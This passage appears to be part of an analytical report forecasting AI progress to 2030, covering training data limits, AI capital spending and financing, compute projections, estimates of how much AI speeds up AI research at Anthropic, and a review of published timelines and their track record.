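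Beyond that point, companies would have to use less suitable data. The internet has about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images, which the 2024 study counted as roughly 400 trillion tokens. It is unclear how much training on them would improve a model's reasoning or writing. Copyright could also make it harder to use books and newspapers, which are some of the best text.

The other option is synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write. The 2024 study cites research in which letting a model reason step by step improved its output about as much as ten times the training compute would have, at ten times the cost per token. Suppose a company uses this method to write all the training text for a model with ten times the compute of its current one:

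- Writing a token normally takes about 2 operations per parameter of the current model. With step-by-step reasoning, it takes about 20.
- The new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on that token takes 6 × 3.16, or about 19.

Generating the text would therefore roughly double the cost of training. That is affordable, but the calculation assumes that the new model learns as much from this text as from human writing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that the benefit of paraphrased text levelled off in small models. Like reinforcement learning, synthetic data works best where a computer can throw out wrong answers. A company short of text can also move compute to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. So a shortage of text would probably slow progress from about 2028 in subjects where answers are hard to check, without stopping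 the growth of compute.

### Money

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

Most of this money has come from the profits of a few very large companies, but those profits can no longer cover it. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses bring in (operating cash flow) has grown about 23%. Based on those trends, Epoch AI expected free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, to turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta.

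Both companies' free cash flow turned negative sooner. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its capital spending in the third quarter equalled 121% of operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

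A company with negative free cash flow can still be financially healthy. Alphabet is very profitable, and Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities. But further growth then depends on outside investors. If the five companies' spending and cash flow were equal in late 2026 and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year, spending would be 3.7 times cash flow four years later, and investors would have to provide nearly three-quarters of the money.

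The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, and expects the industry's financing needs to rise again in 2027. Seven companies also have about $3 trillion of commitments that they do not carry on their balance sheets, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis described in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

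Several figures support the case that revenue will sustain the growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, which is very large but not out of proportion to its sales. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its profit margin widened. Customers have also bid up the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026, which would be unlikely if there were a glut.

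Lenders seem to find this persuasive. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the *immediate* limit on compute.

The same deals also carry risks. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support for the rent on the data centres. If Anthropic failed, both companies would lose a major customer and owe its lenders money at the same time. Lenders without Broadcom's support, who are also repaid last, asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for lenders with it.

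Shareholders are also getting nervous. Alphabet's stock fell more than 11% after its October results, and Meta's fell 7%. Alphabet still plans to raise capital spending from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, but that 50% growth is short of 70%.

The sums needed later in the decade are the main reason to doubt that the pace can last. If the industry spends $1 trillion in 2027 and spending grows 70% a year, it will reach $4.9 trillion in 2030, about 4% of today's world output and more than a hundred times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling the amount of new compute every year would require spending to triple annually. It would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's world output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

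Compute growth is unlikely to fall sharply before 2028, unless there is a financial crisis, because contracts and construction are already under way. After that, money looks more likely than electricity to limit growth first, contrary to what the 2024 study expected.

### Projecting training compute to the end of 2030

The table below starts from a largest training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and applies each of three growth rates for four years. The power figures use the 2024 study's ratio of 6 gigawatts for 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The cost figures use an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Information, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. This covers building the site, which the AI company could use for other work afterwards. The last column assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter.

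| Yearly growth | Total growth | Factors of ten | Largest run (FLOP) | Power | Cost of site | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 times | 1.2 | 8 × 10^28 | 2.4 GW | $120 billion | 520 trillion |
| 3 times | 81 times | 1.9 | 4 × 10^29 | 12 GW | $600 billion | 1,200 trillion |
| 5 times | 625 times | 2.8 | 3 × 10^30 | 94 GW | $4.7 trillion | 3,200 trillion |

If the true starting point is twice as high, the last four columns change but the factors of ten stay the same.

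Fivefold growth looks out of reach. A single run would need about a fifth of average US electricity generation in 2023. That is twice the study's upper limit for one company, and the run would also be close to the latency limit. Twofold growth looks rather low. If Hyperion opens on time and runs for nine months at a third of its peak speed, it could do about 6 × 10^28 operations by late 2028, most of the way to the 2030 figure in the first row.

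The world's total stock of AI chips gives another way to choose between the rates. Take 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, let chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and ignore chips that wear out:

- If spending stays flat, the stock grows 6-fold by the end of 2030, or 1.6-fold a year.
- If spending grows 23% a year, in line with the cash flow of the large companies, the stock grows 10-fold, or 1.8-fold a year.
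- If spending grows 70% a year, the stock grows 27-fold, or 2.3-fold a year.

A leading developer that also doubled its share of the stock would add about 20% to each yearly rate, giving a range of 1.9 to 2.7. Growth of two to three times a year is therefore the most reasonable assumption, with the lower half of that range more likely if investors pull back. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use between 8 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's original estimate. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the excess loss (the loss above the formula's floor), so this growth would leave between a half and two-thirds of today's excess loss.

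Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better methods and data as well as physical compute, has grown about tenfold a year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues found for the years to 2023, tenfold growth requires physical compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. If physical compute grows only 2.3-fold, effective compute would grow 6.4-fold a year, or 3.2 factors of ten by the end of 2030 instead of 4. Efficiency would have to improve 4.3-fold a year to make up the difference, which is about one and a half times as fast as 2.8-fold on a logarithmic scale.

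## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

AI could make up that difference by doing part of the research that finds better methods, since those methods would produce better AI that could do more of the research. If this feedback loop is weak, progress to 2030 depends mainly on chips, money and human researchers. If it is strong, a company could reach superintelligence without many more chips than it has now.

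### The condition for acceleration on fixed compute

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps getting faster even though the stock of chips hardly grows. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. Davidson explains that many models capture this in one number:

r = (growth rate of software efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research input)

If r is 2, doubling the total research input doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the input.

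Suppose AI already does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. That factor is below 1 only if r is above 1. In other words, each doubling of research input must more than double efficiency, or progress won't speed up. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

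| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 15 months |

No company could stay in the last row forever, because r would fall as software approached the limits of the hardware. But one might stay there long enough to matter by 2030.

Estimates of r from past progress may be too high, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, researchers discover a new network design when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP. Years later, they measure its benefit at 10^25 FLOP and find a fourfold gain. Part of that gain came from the thousandfold growth in compute, which would not happen during an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

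Davidson thinks the error is small because AI companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent recipe, and compute grows perhaps threefold between the two, not a thousandfold. But even a small correction could matter. In Davidson's earlier example of the 2025 and 2026 recipes, the efficiency factor was 3.3 at the new scale and 2.5 at the old one. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers r by about a quarter, since ln 2.5 is about three-quarters of ln 3.3. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still gives an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which doesn't. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed for this correction. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

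### What slows the loop

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but not for how well AI labour can substitute for everything else research needs.

Chips for experiments are the most obvious example. Suppose doubling the amount of AI labour on the same chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to share the same experiments. For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above 2 instead of 1. People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the compute experiments need, since a company can train a model of the same ability with less. That is true for ideas that a small run can test, but less so for methods that show their benefit only at full scale. How much the limited supply of chips slows research therefore depends partly on how many important ideas need full-scale tests.

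The need for research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, also limits the speedup. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time. If AI made coding 20 times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Models are much weaker at the remaining work, such as designing evaluations.

Retraining also takes time. A better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until the company has trained a new model with it, and the largest runs last three to four months. The fourth doubling in the last row of the table takes 2.1 months, which is too short for a full-size run, though a company could apply some improvements sooner through post-training. Lifland and colleagues added retraining to their model in August 2026 and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

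### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research today comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

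According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

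| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that AI speeds up well-specified tasks by a factor of about 2, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

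METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

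Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to rely on METR's conclusion about the point that matters most for 2027.

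Anthropic's description of its own position is also disputed. In August, the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

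A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but says those models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the unredacted report.

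### How much research help a 1.7-fold speed-up requires

Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough check gives the same answer, since 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. By the same calculation, AI's part would be 1.2 if the total speed-up were 1.3, and 2.4 if it were 3.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of *all* progress is much larger than it sounds. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that AI assistance speeds up research but doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. Linch adds that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

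In the previous section, physical compute grew 3.6-fold and better methods added a 2.8-fold gain, so methods account for 45% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. For the total to grow 1.7 times as fast without faster growth in physical compute, methods have to improve about 2.6 times as fast. The company needs 2.6 times as much labour to achieve this if research speed rises in proportion to labour, but 6.6 times as much if research speed rises only with the square root of labour because experiments are scarce.

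Direct estimates of that labour gain vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their speed-up from AI at 4 times on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

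In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, of a 1.7-fold gain in research labour. Under the assumptions above, this would speed up overall progress at most 1.3-fold. That is also the top of the range he had expected for 2026. So if METR is right, either AI was already helping researchers far more than Greenblatt thought, or its help grew very quickly in the autumn.

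### A delayed gain from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, and suspects instead that the company got OpenAI's 2024 gain from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the industry's best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. In fact each company doubled its pace once.

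This account also explains METR's figure of 1.4 fairly well. If other developers had already got the gain from reinforcement learning by October 2025, their pace before then was high, so including them makes the change since then look smaller. The account also fits Epoch AI's results, since the acceleration they showed was mostly in programming and mathematics.

Two replies use Anthropic's scores to show that its pace changed, but a late gain from reinforcement learning would change the pace too. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its model Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with such a jump and still needed a pace 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one afterwards.

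A better reply is that METR saw Anthropic's metrics on reinforcement learning and the compute it used in each area of training, so it could look for exactly this cause, and it still gave AI most of the credit. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Even so, the 80% is a guess by people who call it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not all agree. dprkay notes that of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

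AI speeds up progress 1.7 times if it accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, but only 1.4 times if it accounts for half. It seems reasonable to plan for that whole range. Even if the speed-up never grew, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring as much progress as 5.6 to 6.8 years at the old pace, provided compute kept growing as before.

The two explanations imply different trends in Anthropic's scores for 2027. If the cause is reinforcement learning, the scores would keep rising in a straight line, or rise more slowly as reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up. dprkay suspects that it already takes too large a share of training compute to double again. If the cause is AI speeding up its own development, the scores would rise at an increasing rate.

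### A model with three numbers

Lifland and colleagues published a very simple model in August 2026 to predict when the loop will speed up. It covers only the first milestone, the Automated Coder, and takes three inputs: today's coding uplift U₀ (how many times faster AI makes coding), the time d in which "uplift minus 1" doubles, and the uplift U₁ that an Automated Coder would provide.

Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. If the remainder grows exponentially, the waiting time is

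t = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three forecasters, used an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. "Uplift minus 1" then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The doubling time of 5 months is a compromise. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so "uplift minus 1" doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months to give weight to colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees exaggerate "uplift minus 1" by the same factor every time, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. The threshold is also uncertain, since it is 32 in the full AI Futures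 Model.

| Doubling time | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 21 months (May 2028) | 25 months (September 2028) |
| 3.5 months | 15 months (November 2027) | 17 months (January 2028) |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling, so the date depends far more on today's uplift. With the survey's figure of 4, a 5-month doubling time and a threshold of 20, the model predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive in September 2027. An experiment by METR found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which would move the date to between May 2029 and spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. But if forecasters can't agree whether the uplift is 1.2 or 4, the model can't predict the date to within a year.

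### The AI Futures Model

The full model simulates the whole loop in small time steps. At each step, it calculates how much research a company gets done with its human and AI coders, experiment compute and research taste. The research makes software more efficient. Software efficiency and training compute together give the next AI model's effective compute. This determines how well that model codes and chooses experiments in the next step.

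The simulation passes through three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI takes over more and more of the programming until it reaches the Automated Coder. Humans still choose the experiments.
2. **Research taste.** AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. **The closed loop.** AI does the research by itself. Whether progress then explodes or fizzles depends on the returns to research and on the supply of compute, as in the table for r.

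The forecasters set the difficulty of the first stage in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift or AI companies' revenue. In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring.

METR's assessment then took them by surprise. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In response, Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler methods and also "filtered" the full model, keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. Each method gives a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

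| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
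| Full model, keeping histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the last date moved later. All things considered, they expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

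Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR has mistaken a gain from reinforcement learning for a gain from AI assistance, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

Another weakness of the filtered model is that, in the typical history that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the best models' failures that autumn at designing evaluations and picking out key findings, though the AI inside Anthropic may have been better at Anthropic's own research.

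It is also unclear how much one surprising report should change a forecast. If METR would reach its conclusion 80% of the time when the speed-up is really that large and 10% of the time when it isn't, Kokotajlo's 4% chance of a speed-up that large would rise to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable if they never fully trusted the 4%. But a model that was this wrong about the present is a weak guide to the next twelve months, and it could err in either direction.

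### The case for strong bottlenecks

OpenAI has published much more detailed data on its own research than Anthropic has, and the data look less like explosive acceleration. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers use about ten times as many tokens as they did in July. Code per contributor has also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if AI were nearly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, we should see a similar speedup at OpenAI.

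A shortage of chips for experiments would produce this pattern. With ten times as much AI labour, a lab could write more code and analyse results more thoroughly, but it would still run the same number of experiments. The number of experiments isn't a perfect measure, because AI could help researchers choose better ones or run larger ones. But that depends on research taste, the ability for which there is least evidence.

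Naam adds that AI is improving slowly at real work inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete there with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicts. On this view, the feedback loop between AI and AI research is slow because AI still fails at the short, messy tasks that make up most research. Anthropic could be well ahead of OpenAI here, but it hasn't released comparable data.

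AI labour also costs money. By mid-August, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of token use was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay acknowledges that the cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of that, or $750. Four more doublings would still bring it to $12,000 per researcher per day, and the chips that generate those tokens can't run experiments at the same time. The rapid growth in token use since July can't continue for long without cheaper models.

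These arguments are stronger against an intelligence explosion in 2027 than against one by 2030. Companies will probably have several times as many chips by then, and research taste could improve a great deal in four years. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who refitted the Chinchilla formula, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

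## Weigh the published forecasts and reach a probability

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are close together compared with the full range of published forecasts. Some people think superintelligence could well arrive in 2027, while others don't expect even human-level AI until the 2050s. Part of this range comes from different definitions, publication dates and assumptions about policy, which a reader can correct for. The rest is real disagreement, and the record of past forecasts gives some idea of whom to trust.

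### Company leaders and close observers

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates, but the forecasts here are all for milestones short of superintelligence. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), these leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

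Paul Christiano's forecast is much closer to this report's question. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have little chance of competing with or controlling. He spoke as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His reasons included METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month.

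A one-year forecast gives only a rough range for 2030. If the chance of superintelligence were one-third in every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 1 − (2/3)^4.1, or 81%. But if it didn't arrive in 2027, that would suggest a bottleneck, and the chance for each later year should be lower. Christiano's figure therefore probably implies something between 33% and 81%, assuming nobody slows down.

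Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it matches the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is one step below superintelligence.

AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI is good at persistently combining known ideas, and he thinks this ability will matter even more in AI research, where companies care mainly about whether a method works. He cites a researcher friend who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. The example is weaker than it looks, because in 2015 nobody knew which of many combinations would work, and AI researchers would still need compute to test them.

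Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he disagrees with Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly about the software intelligence explosion. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years because he thinks there is too little evidence for such a strong feedback loop. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably speed up a lot after that.

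### Forecasting platforms, an expert panel and a survey

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has a question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. In February 2025, the median forecast was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved to June 2033, and in July 2026 it was back to November 2030. Superintelligence requires much greater intellectual ability than this, but it doesn't require a robot.

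Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on the same question, gave an expected year of 2036. That is a mean, which even a small chance of a date late in the century makes later, so it could be consistent with a median of 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the April and May results from its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions). To count as AGI for the panel, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

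The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Headlines that give 2050 as the forecast omit the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying the medians is only approximately right, but it gives a 20% chance by 2039 and an overall median date in the late 2050s. The chance by 2030 must be well below 20%, and this milestone is easier than superintelligence.

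Another often-quoted figure from the same panel, 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* says that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this, but a reader pointed out that the question asked what *percentage of panellists* would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose it, and that they would be wrong, would still answer 23%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* shows how easily readers mistake the panel's answers for a forecast of superintelligence.

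The latest large survey of AI researchers dates from December 2024, before most of the progress that led other people to change their forecasts. It also shares a weakness with the 2023 survey, in which a small change of wording moved the answers by decades. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that analysts also have to make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

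### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to become about as important as electricity, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This argument is about deployment, so it has little bearing on whether a company can build superintelligence by 2030.

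Another of their arguments does bear on it. They doubt that AI can far outperform people at most real tasks, since these are often hard because the world is unpredictable. For example, they predicted that AI would not forecast world events meaningfully better than trained people.

Suppose the median professional gets 70% of such forecasts right, the best human gets 80%, and nobody could get more than 85% from the available information. The AI Futures Project's test requires a superintelligence to lead the best human by twice that person's lead over the median. That would take a score of 100%, which is above the 85% limit. If many jobs are like this, no AI could meet the strictest definition. But an AI could be far faster than any expert and know far more, which would matter in most jobs. So the argument is stronger against meeting the exact definition than against the possibility of AI that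 people could not compete with.

Other critics think current methods lack an essential ability. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models alone can't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to develop AI that learns how the physical world behaves. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, wrote in 2026 that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find new fields of enquiry.

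Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. This is a good argument about proofs but a weaker one about AI research, because choosing which experiment to run is a way of asking a good question, and the best models did this badly in Epoch AI's and METR's tests.

Patel himself has argued for a year and a half that models can't learn on the job as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress described in his essay. Patel agrees that weak learning makes today's models less productive. He and Kokotajlo expect automated research to help overcome such limitations, while Erdil sees too little evidence that research would speed up that much. So someone can accept the sceptics' description of current models and still expect superintelligence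 by 2030.

In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) objects to the word "AI" because it covers spam filters, the best current models and systems that don't exist. This lets the industry use the success of real systems to sell imaginary ones. "A.I. isn't vaporware", he writes, but he thinks the promised AI future is. This is a fair warning about marketing, but it doesn't help estimate how fast the best models will improve.

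### Who has been right so far?

In 2020, Cotra made the most influential early forecast by comparing AI with the brain. The method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network of about that power.
3. Project when someone could afford it, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved the date to about 2040. The original forecast assumed, far too pessimistically, that better algorithms would halve the necessary compute every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that this takes eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls about 500-fold in six years, compared with about 5-fold if it halves every two and a half years.

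Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Some of the clearest misses were:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
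| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When a leader said that something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months. Applying the same rule to Anthropic's statement of March 2025, which looked about 21 months ahead, gives a range from late 2026 to mid-2030. But this is a large extrapolation from a rule about short-term forecasts, and the statement was about matching Nobel Prize winners rather than superintelligence.

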